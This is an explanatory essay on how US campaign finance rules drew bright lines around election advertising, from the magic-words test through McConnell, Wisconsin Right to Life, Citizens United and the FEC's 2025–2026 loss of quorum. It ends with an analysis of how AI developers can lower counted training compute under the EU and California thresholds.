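Critics had more success with the question about an ad's purpose. Krasno and Seltz wrote that the students had answered it for 99 percent of the ads, with "a high degree of accuracy". As evidence, they pointed out that 61 percent of the issue ads coded as genuine gave a toll-free number, compared with 7 percent of the shams. Twenty-five percent of the genuine ads mentioned specific bills, compared with 4 percent of the shams.

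Smith replied that readers could not tell whether they would have coded the ads the same way. He added that 39 percent of the supposedly genuine ads had no toll-free number, and that if the law relied on such numbers, the sponsors of sham ads would start including them.

In 2002 the people challenging the new law in court hired a political scientist, James Gibson, to examine the studies. The Brennan Center asked another, Arthur Lupia, to respond, and *Rebuttal Report of Dr. Arthur Lupia* (2002) quotes Gibson's criticisms at length. Gibson suspected that nobody had trained the students. He complained that the authors were advocates, that no outside reviewers had vetted the work, and that the researchers kept changing the database, so he could not reproduce some of the published figures. He also noted that the coders had recorded each ad's main focus as well as its purpose. Of the ads that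 showed a candidate in the last 60 days of the 1998 campaign, he said, the vast majority focused mainly on issues.

Lupia answered that an ad can focus on policy to win votes, so the coders had not contradicted themselves. The Kentucky party's ad, for example, was entirely about taxes. He thought it was normal for researchers to correct a large database. He also pointed out that Gibson's side had most of the 1998 storyboards and all of those from 2000, but had not hired its own coders to repeat the work, although this would have been cheap.

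Lupia's answer on purpose and focus is convincing, but Gibson's worry about independence is harder to dismiss. The Brennan Center's *Buying Time 2000* explains that its authors reexamined every group ad from the last 60 days because that count was important for policy, and that Kenneth Goldstein, the professor in charge of the coding, made all the final decisions. The checks were mostly factual, such as whether the ad featured a candidate, but the researchers were checking their own project's work. This criticism applies less to the 9 percent figure, since anyone with the scripts can look for the words.

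### Seven percent or 64 percent?

Reformers wanted the law to cover any broadcast ad that named a candidate within 60 days of a general election and reached that candidate's voters. The coding affected estimates of how many genuine issue ads this rule would catch by mistake.

Krasno and Seltz tested a version of it on the 1998 data and found that it would have covered 82 percent of the sham ads and 7 percent of the genuine ones. Gibson argued that the second figure should be higher, perhaps as high as 64 percent. According to Lupia, the two sides differed largely because they divided by different totals.

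Suppose genuine issue ads air 1,000 times in a year, and 70 of those broadcasts name a candidate in the last 60 days before the election. Sham ads that name a candidate air 130 times in the same 60 days. The rule covers 70 of the 1,000 genuine broadcasts, or 7 percent, which is the kind of figure Krasno and Seltz reported. It measures how much of the year's genuine issue advertising the rule affects. But the rule covers 200 broadcasts altogether, and 70 of them, or 35 percent, are genuine. Gibson wanted this second kind of figure because it measures how often the rule is wrong about the ads it covers. Lupia thought a reasonable person could want to know both.

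In the 2000 study, Holman and McLoughlin switched measures. They reported that less than 1 percent of the ads the rule covered would have been genuine, which is closer to what Gibson asked than to what the 7 percent measured. Politicians sometimes confused the two measures. Roll Call's *Issue Ad Report at Heart of Reform Debate* (2003) quotes Senator Olympia Snowe telling the Senate that the rule would have caught 1 percent of the year's genuine issue ads that mentioned federal candidates.

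All these percentages depend on very few ads. The Brennan Center said the rule would have caught only two distinct genuine ads out of the 2,100 or more in the 1998 study. If the coders had classified a few other ads differently, the figures could have changed a lot.

In Smith's view, no such figure could justify the rule, because the First Amendment does not allow the government to silence even 7 percent of genuine issue ads. "Silence" is a strong word, since corporations and unions could still have paid for the ads through PACs. But a group without a PAC might well not have run its ads.

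### Were the magic words worth anything to sponsors?

Apollonio and Carne tested the claim that the magic words made no difference by looking at how interest groups spent their money. A group that used the words had to report its spending and pay with restricted funds. If ads without the words worked just as well, no experienced group would run ads with them.

Of 20 groups that ran issue ads in 1998, five also made independent expenditures, the legal term for spending on express advocacy that a candidate has not arranged.

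| Group | Issue ads, 1998 | Independent expenditures, 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American Medical Association | $70,731 | $1,758,132 |
| National Education Association | $57,078 | $1,380,931 |
| League of Conservation Voters | $301,535 | $1,335,733 |
| National Right to Life Committee | $46,309 | $1,290,349 |
| Sierra Club | $99,617 | $112,109 |

Four of the five groups spent several times more on independent expenditures. Apollonio and Carne write that all five did, but the Sierra Club's two figures are nearly equal. All five appeared on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 100 most powerful lobbying groups, so inexperience does not explain their choice.

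Carne also interviewed 18 interest group officials and six political professionals. The officials said telling people how to vote made an ad more effective, especially near the election. One complained that with issue advocacy "you can't really close the loop". Nearly all of them thought independent expenditures could move the result by two or three percentage points.

The study shows that influential groups valued the words, but it is weaker evidence that they would have accepted the legal burdens just to use them. A group that already has a PAC has met most of those burdens. It can pay for express advocacy with the PAC's money but not with money from a corporation's or union's treasury, so it has good reason to buy both kinds of ad even if they work equally well. The spending figures are also hard to compare because those for issue ads cover only television airtime in the 75 largest markets.

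Far more money went into ads without the words of express advocacy. The Congressional Research Service put independent expenditures in 2000 at $26 million, and even its low estimate for issue advocacy was eight times that. The AFL-CIO, the biggest outside sponsor of issue ads in the 1998 data, made no independent expenditures that year, though it spent $2.8 million on express advocacy to its own members.

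### Was it a loophole?

Reformers called the gap a loophole. Smith rejects the word because he thinks the First Amendment protects discussion of issues even when it changes votes. In his view, Congress never had the power to regulate these ads, so their sponsors were not escaping a law that should have covered them. He compares the express advocacy test to libel law, where the Supreme Court deliberately made it hard for public officials to win. In *McConnell v. FEC*, a critique of the 2003 ruling, Jaffe similarly complains that the justices undervalued the speech by looking instead at the money that paid for it.

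Some issue ads do contribute to public debate. In 1993 health insurers spent $6.5 million on ads in which a couple called Harry and Louise criticized President Clinton's health plan over breakfast. Even Pepper, who wanted a wider legal test, thought such campaigns enriched policy discussion. A sponsor fighting a bill in October of an election year may also have a good reason to name the member of Congress who wrote it.

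Kollar-Kotelly disagreed with Smith about what the Supreme Court had decided in *Buckley*. She concluded, and a second judge on the three-judge panel agreed, that the justices had adopted the express advocacy test to repair a vaguely worded statute, and that Congress remained free to write a clearer and broader one. Counting sham ads cannot settle whether they went through a gap in the wording that Congress could close, as the two judges believed, or whether that gap marked a constitutional limit on what Congress could regulate, as it did in Smith's view.

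The sponsors' conduct was avoidance on either view. Congress had barred corporate treasury money from federal elections for most of a century, and union money for more than fifty years. The sponsors defeated the purpose of these bans without using the words that would have made them apply. Smith argues that the Constitution protects their right to do so.

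## Did the later campaign rules work better?

In 2002 Congress replaced the magic words test with a line that was harder to avoid but covered more speech that had little to do with elections. The test in the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act, often called McCain-Feingold, depended on where an ad ran, whom it named, when it aired and who could receive it, rather than on its wording. A sponsor could drop the words "vote for" and keep almost all of an ad's effect, but running the ad in July or leaving out the candidate's name usually made it a weaker election ad.

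### The 2002 definition

Congress called the new category an "electioneering communication". As Stevens and O'Connor explained in *McConnell v. FEC*, an ad belongs to it if it meets four conditions:

1. It runs on broadcast, cable or satellite television or radio.
2. It refers to a clearly identified candidate for federal office.
3. It airs in the 60 days before a general, special or runoff election, or in the 30 days before a primary or a party convention or caucus that can nominate a candidate.
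4. At least 50,000 people in the state or district that the candidate wants to represent can receive it.

Congress did not apply the fourth condition to presidential candidates, but the FEC added its own version by regulation for presidential primaries. It covers ads that can reach 50,000 people in a state holding a primary within 30 days.

A sponsor could check all four conditions before buying airtime. If the ad met them, corporations and unions could not pay for it from their general funds, though their PACs could. Anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on such ads had to report it to the FEC within 24 hours and name everyone who shared the cost. Sponsors who paid from certain separate accounts also had to name donors of $1,000 or more. An ad coordinated with a candidate counted as a contribution, even without express advocacy.

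To stop sponsors from getting around the $10,000 trigger by delaying payment, Congress counted money as spent once a sponsor signed a contract to spend it. Otherwise, a group could order $19,000 of ads for the last week of a campaign, pay $9,500 in October and the rest in January, and never have to report, because neither year's payments would exceed $10,000. A lower court struck down this provision because some contracts might never be performed, but the Supreme Court restored it, citing the loophole.

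Congress also wrote a back-up standard in case the courts rejected the main, bright-line definition. The back-up would apply to broadcast, cable and satellite ads that promote, support, attack or oppose a candidate, but only if the ad was also "suggestive of no plausible meaning other than an exhortation to vote" for or against someone. It had no 30-day or 60-day window. Bopp and Coleson (2010), in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, trace the back-up's wording to the Ninth Circuit's test in the Furgatch case.

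### Why the Supreme Court accepted the new line

Opponents of the Act argued, as Smith had, that *Buckley* had made express advocacy a constitutional boundary. Before 2003 several lower courts had struck down state laws for this reason. According to the Brennan Center, one of these was a Vermont law that required sponsors to report certain messages naming a candidate in the 30 days before an election.

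In *McConnell* the majority agreed with Judge Kollar-Kotelly that the boundary came from the old statute's vague wording and that Congress could replace it. Stevens and O'Connor called the magic words test "functionally meaningless" because sponsors could easily avoid the words and would seldom have chosen them anyway. They quoted a political consultant who thought it "rarely advisable to use such clumsy words". All three trial judges had reached the same conclusion about the test, though they disagreed about much else.

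The majority held that the new definition was not vague, because its parts were "easily understood and objectively determinable". Whether it was overbroad depended on how many genuine issue ads it covered, which was what the dispute over the *Buying Time* studies was about. The majority did not settle on a percentage, but it found that the vast majority of the ads covered had been meant to influence elections. It added that sponsors of genuine issue ads could leave out the candidate's name or pay through a PAC.

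That advice works for a group that wants to discuss health insurance in general, but less well for one trying to change a particular senator's vote, because the senator's name is part of the message. Groups of the second kind soon brought the next case.

Opponents also complained that the definition left out newspaper and internet ads. The majority replied that Congress could deal with the worst part of a problem first, which in this case had been television. It compared the complaint to objecting that the law ignored ads run 61 days before an election. The justices therefore knew when they upheld the line that advertisers could avoid it by running ads earlier or in other media.

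### The return to a standard

On July 26, 2004, the anti-abortion group Wisconsin Right to Life began running ads about senators who were blocking votes on President Bush's judicial nominees. The ads told people to contact Wisconsin's two senators, Russ Feingold and Herb Kohl, and urge them to oppose the delays. Feingold was running for re-election, and the 30-day window before his primary opened on August 15. The 60-day window before the general election opened before the first one closed, so the group could not use its general funds for the ads for about eleven weeks, until after the vote on November 2.

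The group sued and stopped running the ads while it waited. In *Federal Election Commission v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007), five Supreme Court justices agreed that the ban could not apply to these ads, but for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the controlling opinion, which only Justice Alito joined in full. Roberts would apply the ban to an ad only if it had "no reasonable interpretation" except as a call to elect or defeat a particular candidate.

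He then applied this test to the Wisconsin ads, which took a position on a legislative issue and asked viewers to contact officials about it. The ads did not mention an election, a party or an opponent, and they did not discuss anyone's character or fitness for office. A reasonable viewer could see them as an attempt to change the senators' conduct, so the group could pay for them from its general funds.

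The four dissenters thought the ads were basically the kind that *McConnell* had allowed Congress to regulate. The Brennan Center notes that the Senate was in recess at the time, which weakens the argument that a call to Feingold was urgent. But the ads also named Kohl, who was not up for election.

Roberts wanted courts to decide such cases from the ad itself. He rejected any inquiry into the sponsor's intent or the ad's effect on voters, because gathering the evidence could itself deter people from speaking. He also warned against an "open-ended rough-and-tumble of factors", which would invite long arguments and appeals.

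Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Kennedy and Thomas, agreed with the result but thought Roberts's test was itself too vague. He argued that if *Buckley* had ruled out vague tests in a statute, judges could not use one to create exceptions to a statute. He also saw no clear test that could replace it, because a clear exemption that protected every genuine issue ad would exempt so many of the ads Congress had banned that the ban as a whole would be overbroad. He would have struck down the ban.

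A footnote to Roberts's opinion partly answers Scalia. Bopp and Coleson, who represented the Wisconsin group, point out that Roberts confined his test to ads that already met the 2002 definition and thought it would be too vague anywhere else. A sponsor whose ad ran in June, or in a newspaper, never had to consider it. The bright line limited how many sponsors had to deal with the standard, although those whose ads met the definition still faced uncertainty.

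Bopp and Coleson also show that Roberts's wording closely follows the Ninth Circuit's. The law had more or less returned to the 1987 test that most courts had refused to follow, but only for broadcast ads that named a candidate shortly before an election.

### The eleven-factor rule

The FEC then had to turn Roberts's sentence into a regulation. It had earlier rejected a request to exempt "grassroots lobbying", meaning ads that ask the public to contact officials about legislation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the AFL-CIO, which usually oppose each other, had both signed that request.

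The regulation the FEC adopted after the ruling, reproduced by the Brennan Center, began with a safe harbor, a set of conditions that guaranteed an ad an exemption from the funding ban. To qualify, an ad could not mention an election, a candidacy, a party, an opponent or voting, or take a position on a candidate's character, qualifications or fitness for office. It also had to either focus on a public issue and urge the candidate or the public to act on it, or propose a commercial transaction, such as buying a book.

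If an ad missed the safe harbor, the FEC weighed it case by case. Mentioning an election or attacking a candidate's character counted toward express advocacy. Three kinds of content counted against it: a focus on a public issue with an appeal about it, a commercial proposal, and a call for some action other than voting or donating. One way to reach the critics' count of eleven is to add the five subjects an ad could mention, the three judgments it could make about a candidate and these three kinds of content. The FEC promised to resolve any doubt in the sponsor's favor.

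The table applies the definition and the regulation to four cases, treating the older ads as if both had already existed.

| Message | 2002 definition | FEC's 2007 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin Right to Life's ads, shown within the window | Covered | Exempt under the safe harbor |
| The Yellowtail ad, shown in Montana two weeks before the vote | Covered | Uncertain |
| Furgatch's newspaper ad against President Carter | Not covered, because it was in print | Did not apply |
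| *Hillary: The Movie*, offered on cable just before primaries | Covered | Not exempt, on the Supreme Court's reading of the 2007 test |

The Yellowtail ad shows where the regulation became hard to use. The ad missed the safe harbor because it attacked Yellowtail's character, but it ended by asking viewers to call him, which was an appeal for something other than a vote. Officials would have had to decide whether the attack or the appeal mattered more, and a lawyer advising the sponsor in October could only have guessed what they would decide.

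Bopp and Coleson had asked the FEC for a regulation and objected to the one it wrote. They think Roberts's test might have worked if the FEC had required an actual appeal to vote, instead of looking for signs of support or opposition. Their reading would have been easier to apply. It would also have exempted the Yellowtail ad, because the ad never asked for a vote, and nearly restored the magic-words test.

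Few people were satisfied with the 2007 test. Samsel (2009), in *Peering into the Campaign Finance Law Crystal Ball*, counts seven justices who criticized it and quotes Alito's warning that if the test turned out to chill political speech, someone would presumably ask the Court to reconsider *McConnell*. Samsel proposed striking down the main definition and using the back-up, with guidelines on what counted as promoting or attacking a candidate.

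### What *Citizens United* ended and what it kept

Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a documentary attacking Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for president. According to the ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC, 558 U.S. 310* (2010), reproduced by Justia, the group wanted to offer the film through video-on-demand within 30 days of the 2008 primaries. It feared prosecution because some of its funding came from businesses, so it sued.

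Writing for the majority, Justice Kennedy attacked the FEC's regulation as a "two-part, 11-factor balancing test" and said it was exactly what Roberts had tried to prevent. He added that the FEC had issued 568 pages of regulations, 1,278 pages of explanations and 1,771 advisory opinions since 1975. He thought a cautious speaker had little choice but to ask the agency for permission, and that many would stay silent instead.

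The opinion did not measure how much speech groups had given up. The film was also an odd example of the problem, because the 2007 test, as the justices read it, gave a definite answer. They rejected the argument that the film fell outside the test and concluded that the ban applied. Kennedy left out the FEC's promise to resolve doubts in favor of speakers.

His point about time was stronger. Citizens United had to wait until two years after the 2008 primaries to learn whether it could have offered its film during them. Wisconsin Right to Life had waited almost three years for its answer. Both delays came from constitutional challenges, not from the FEC weighing eleven factors, but a sponsor with a close case under the regulation could have faced a similar wait. By then the election would be over, and the sponsor would have lost the audience it wanted.

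The Court held that the government cannot prohibit independent election spending by corporations at all, even on ads that say "vote for", though it could have narrowed the ban again. Samsel's proposal to use the back-up definition no longer helped, because the ban was unconstitutional however the law defined the ads it covered. But the Court left much of the 2002 system in place.

| Rule | After *Citizens United* |
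| --- | --- |
| Ban on corporate and union general funds for electioneering communications | Ended |
| Older ban on corporate and union general funds for independent express advocacy | Ended |
| Ban on corporate and union contributions to federal candidates | Still in force |
| Reports on electioneering communications above $10,000 a year | Upheld |
| Statements in the ads about who paid for them | Upheld |

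Only Justice Thomas would have struck down the disclosure rules, because he feared that opponents would retaliate against donors whose names became public. The other justices accepted disclosure because it does not stop anyone from speaking. A group could still seek an exemption by showing that its own donors faced threats.

The bright line therefore survived for disclosure. An ad that names a candidate a week before the vote can trigger a report even if it is really about a bill. The justices accepted such mistakes when the sponsor only had to file paperwork, but not when the sponsor lost the right to run the ad.

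### Where the money could go

A sponsor can escape the 2002 definition by avoiding any one of its conditions. In 2004, for example, Wisconsin Right to Life could legally run its ads until August 14, and any other sponsor could likewise advertise just before a window opened. But an ad seen 61 days before the vote is not a perfect substitute for one seen the day before. The Annenberg data from the 2000 cycle showed sponsors turning heavily to election messages after Labor Day, when more voters are paying attention.

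The way out through the choice of medium became cheaper with time. In 2002 a sponsor who gave up television lost most of the audience. Many viewers have since moved to streaming services and websites, but Congress has not extended the definition to them. Suppose a nonprofit spends $500,000 the week before an election on a video that attacks a senator without using express advocacy. If it buys time on local television stations, it must report the spending. If it puts the same video on a website, the electioneering rule does not apply. (Political committees have to report their spending in either case, as does anyone who pays for express advocacy.)

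State legislators have dealt with this better than Congress. The Brennan Center's *State Electioneering Communication Definitions* counts 25 states with their own versions of the category, most of which cover more than broadcasting. Some of these states had good reason to go further, since mail and newspaper ads often matter more than television in local races.

Donors can stay hidden by giving to a nonprofit, even when the nonprofit reports the ad. A 2007 FEC rule requires corporations, including nonprofits, to name only donors who gave for the purpose of furthering electioneering communications. If a donor gives $1 million for a group's general work and the group spends it on ads the next month, voters see the group's name in the report but not the donor's. A bright-line test determines whether the group must report, but which donors it names depends on their stated purpose, and donors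 can easily avoid stating one.

The rules for super PACs have a different weakness, which is that a donor's name can become public only after an election. Super PACs are committees that may raise unlimited sums for independent spending. They appeared after an appeals court, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010), applied *Citizens United* to limits on contributions. They must name their donors in scheduled reports. For the election of November 3, 2026, the last full report before the vote covered money received through October 14. A super PAC that collected $5 million on October 15 had to report its spending on ads quickly, but could leave the donor's name for a report due on December 3, a month after the election.

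Changing only a date is the simplest way for a sponsor to avoid a bright-line trigger. Issue One, a group that favors tighter rules, asks Congress in its statement *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* to require political advertisers to disclose donors before Election Day and to apply the same rules online as on television.

### Instructions in a red box

Super PACs may not contribute to candidates, so they must not coordinate their spending with candidates. "Redboxing" is a way for super PACs and campaigns to communicate in public. The name comes from the red border that campaigns often put around these messages.

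A candidate might post a web page saying that voters in Milwaukee need to see how Smith lowered the price of medicine, with photographs and a list of supporting facts. A super PAC can read the page and make an ad from it without speaking to the candidate's staff. If a campaign manager sent the same instructions privately, that could be illegal coordination, but the FEC's coordination rules generally exempt information taken from a publicly available source.

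The exemption is sensible because, without it, a group that quoted a candidate's speech might have to prove that it had not planned its ad with the candidate. But it also lets candidates and groups exchange the same information they would in a private meeting, except that they cannot bargain. Counting red boxes shows how common the practice is, but not how much spending the boxes cause. To measure that, researchers would need to know whether groups followed the instructions, and whether they would have spent less on similar candidates who posted none.

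### Does political money behave like water?

The law professors Samuel Issacharoff and Pamela Karlan set out the best-known theory of these movements in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform* (1999), three years before the Act. They compared political money to water. If a law blocks one channel, the money flows into another, because people still want to influence the government after the law changes. They also argued that reform tends to push money from candidates and parties, who answer to voters, to outside groups, which do not.

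The justices who upheld the Act accepted part of this. The essay *First Amendment Basics Redux* quotes their admission in *McConnell* that "Money, like water, will always find an outlet." They did not treat this as a reason to strike down the Act.

The modest form of the hydraulic thesis is that spenders will redirect some of the restricted money, and the strong form is that they will redirect nearly all of it, with about the same effect. Suppose a corporation spent $10 million on television ads naming candidates in the last 60 days of the 2000 campaign. In 2004 it spends $3 million on similar ads before the 60-day window opens, $2 million on mailings and $1 million through its PAC, and keeps the other $4 million.

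Sixty percent of the money still goes into politics, so the modest form of the claim is right. But $4 million has left the campaign, and the PAC's $1 million now comes from limited donations that voters can look up. The $3 million in early ads probably buys less influence than before. Counting only the money still in politics would miss most of what the law achieved.

Total spending by outside groups is therefore poor evidence for the strong form. It also rises when airtime costs more or control of Congress is in doubt. A better test would follow the same sponsors from one election to the next and compare them with wealthy individuals, who could still pay for such ads themselves.

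The period for a clean test is also short, because the full ban applied in only two general elections, those of 2004 and 2006. The Act took effect after the election of November 2002, and the *Wisconsin Right to Life* ruling weakened it in June 2007. Corporate spending on election ads after 2010 is weak evidence of how well the 2002 line worked, because the Court had removed the ban by then.

The 2004 election fits the second part of the theory. The 2002 Act stopped the national parties from raising soft money, but Stevens and O'Connor acknowledged that interest groups could still raise it for voter registration, mailings and any broadcast ads outside the new definition. Wealthy people gave large sums that year to groups known as 527s, after a section of the tax code. One was Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which attacked John Kerry's war record. The FEC later fined it for failing to register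 as a political committee, so in the FEC's view the group had broken the rules, not just avoided them.

This evidence supports the modest form of the thesis but leaves the strong form unproven. Sponsors found ways around every part of the 2002 definition, but several of those ways required them to give something up. Under the magic words test, they could run almost the same ad at the same time to the same viewers. The 2002 definition made them give up at least one of these, until people's viewing habits changed and the Court ended the spending ban.

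### The rules in 2026

The Supreme Court has since also removed the federal caps on what a party could spend in coordination with a candidate. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reports that on June 30 the justices voted 6–3 to let parties spend unlimited amounts on behalf of federal candidates. In 2000 the caps ranged from $33,780 in some House races to $1.6 million in the largest Senate race.

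The ruling is a new test of the hydraulic thesis. If Issacharoff and Karlan were right about where limits push money, some of it should now return from super PACs to the parties. But donors to parties still face contribution limits, so a person who wants to give $10 million at once still has a reason to prefer a super PAC.

The 2002 definition still determines which broadcast ads sponsors must report. Under current FEC guidance, corporations and unions may pay for these ads. But the FEC has been unable to enforce these rules for more than a year and a half. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to act. It fell below four at the end of April 2025 and later dropped to two.

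Garrett (2025), of the Congressional Research Service, explains that without a quorum the FEC cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law. The law stays in force, a later quorum can enforce it, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. Staff have continued to process and publish reports. In April 2026 the FEC's chair wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (Broussard, 2026) that the agency should ideally have six commissioners but would accept four.

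The FEC still had two commissioners during the midterm campaign, which forecasters expected to be part of the most expensive election cycle on record, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). By December, more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026). The Senate was due to vote on December 7 on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, whose confirmation would bring the commission back to four members.

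Even four commissioners may not achieve much, because the agency has a long history of partisan deadlock. During the shutdown, bright lines were easier to follow than standards. A sponsor planning a television ad could still count the days to the election to know whether it had to report the ad. But a sponsor unsure whether its contact with a campaign amounted to coordination could not get an advisory opinion, because issuing one takes four votes. Neither sponsor had much reason to fear a civil penalty before the election.

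## Can a developer stay under a compute threshold without building a weaker model?

A sponsor who left "vote for" out of an ad gave up very little, which made the magic words test easy to avoid. An AI developer who cuts training compute usually gives up more, because models trained with fewer operations tend to be less capable. But several common techniques reduce the legal count of operations more than they reduce capability, so a developer near the threshold can use them to stay below it. Counting rules adopted in 2025 cover some of these techniques but not others.

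### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to run the token through the model and four to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but less than a fifth of the American states' threshold of 10^26.

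Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. One of the guidelines' examples uses Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, the 1.8 × 10^25 run would occupy 10,000 chips for about six weeks.

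The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent in the estimate. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, so the European line is less sharp than it looks. (Providers must keep monitoring their compute and notify the Commission if they find that a model has crossed the line or will do so.)

The obvious way to get the example model under the European line is to use fewer parameters or less text. Halving both would cut the total to 4.5 × 10^24, but it would also make the model weaker. A model's prediction errors fall at a fairly steady rate as training compute rises, a relationship researchers call the scaling laws.

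*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that a compute threshold is difficult to circumvent because, for a given architecture (the way a model's parameters fit together) and training algorithm, a developer can't use less compute and keep the same capability. A threshold based on a benchmark (a standard test of what models can do) would be easier to avoid, because the developer might be able to lower the score without making the model much weaker.

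The argument that staying under a compute threshold means building a weaker model depends on the training method staying fixed, but developers can change it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four resulting gaps in the law: training an existing model further, using one model to train another, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more computing when the model answers requests. The paper discusses the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, which required reports on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and the state laws came later, so some of the paper's criticisms no longer apply.

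### Training an existing model further

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Post-training then refines the model, for example through fine-tuning on a smaller, specially prepared dataset or through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for a first training run and later trains the same model on more data with another 5 × 10^25. Neither run exceeds a threshold of 10^26, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26, so the model crosses the threshold only if the rule adds the runs together.

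| Counting rule | Counted total | Above 10^26? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, if the second run is fine-tuning | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024: later fine-tuning matters only if the model was already above 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal: count further training if it exceeds 15 percent of the original | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
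| California's SB 53 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

SB 53 counts the compute used for later "material modifications," including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, toward its threshold (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The developer in the example therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work in two.

Heim and Koessler left post-training out for practical reasons. The scaling laws described pre-training, and fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, and measuring again each time would be a heavy burden. Pistillo and Villalobos shared this last concern, noting that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, had more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

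They chose the 15 percent cutoff to separate this routine work from what they call disguised retraining. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would reliably improve a model, using data from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. Random variation in that study changed a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, by about 1 percent, so they wanted an improvement of 2 percent. Loss fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so cutting it by 2 percent takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4 percent more, which they rounded up to 15.

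This calculation treats all further training as if it were more pre-training, and newer methods get much more out of each operation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, discussed the problem in a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind. Its main example was OpenAI's o1, which had gone through reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems in steps. Epoch AI's best guess was that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10 percent extra compute. The score on a set of difficult science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and on hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 percent. (Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.)

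A model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, plus reasoning training that adds 10 percent, would total 1.045 × 10^26 operations. California counts the whole amount, so the model is above the line. The 15 percent rule would exclude an addition of that size, so the total would stay at 9.5 × 10^25.

Counting the operations doesn't fully solve the problem, because the law gives each one the same weight. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 5 × 10^24 for reasoning training, and end up with a more capable model than one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations of pre-training alone. The first model would be well below California's threshold. This gap may shrink as developers use more compute for reasoning training, because a rule like California's counts that compute toward the threshold. Epoch AI reported that the compute used for reasoning training was growing about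 tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

### Learning from another model

Distillation, the best-known way to reuse a model, trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is usually larger. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar techniques can cut the compute needed for a new model by a factor of up to about ten.

The figure comes from several kinds of evidence. Orca, a model trained on the outputs of OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the language model it was trained to imitate. In one reinforcement learning experiment, a student model with several expert teachers needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match a model trained from scratch. In another, reusing earlier work cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only had to equal the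 old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

A tenfold saving in training compute is closer to a ceiling than to a typical result. A model's size is not the same as its training compute, and a student model can perform slightly worse than its teacher. DistilBERT, a student of BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's performance with 3 percent of BERT's training compute, according to Epoch AI. In the language-model experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best students matched ordinary models with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

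Even a 2.5-fold reduction in compute would bring a model that normally needs 2 × 10^26 operations down to 8 × 10^25, below the states' threshold. A tenfold reduction would also bring a model that normally needs 9 × 10^26 under the threshold, at 9 × 10^25.

Distillation has since become common among the largest developers. Meta, for example, distilled its small and medium-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes Behemoth, at about 5.2 × 10^25, but not the two smaller models. Developers have a commercial reason to distill regardless of the law, because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run.

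Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher, which a developer trains above the threshold but never releases, selling only the student. This works less well in California, where training the teacher is enough to make the company a frontier developer, although the student itself can still stay below the line. In the EU, the duties apply to models placed on the market. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company's internal use of it is essential to providing a product or service to others. A developer could dispute whether teaching a student counts as such a use.

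### Growing a small model into a large one

In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a small trained model and then trains the larger model that results. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance than a model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 percent.

The range comes from several papers on models far smaller than today's frontier. One method saved 44.7 percent of the compute on a version of BERT and 22.5 percent on a version of GPT-2. The 76 percent figure comes from another method, used on the image classifier DeiT-B. That method saved 39.2 percent on BERT and 59.9 percent on a small GPT model, so the top of the range is a poor guide to language models.

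If these savings held at the frontier, they would mainly help developers already close to the threshold. A model that needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch would need 9.6 × 10^25 with a 20 percent saving, just under the states' threshold. A model that needs 5 × 10^26 would still need 1.2 × 10^26 after a 76 percent saving, which is above the threshold.

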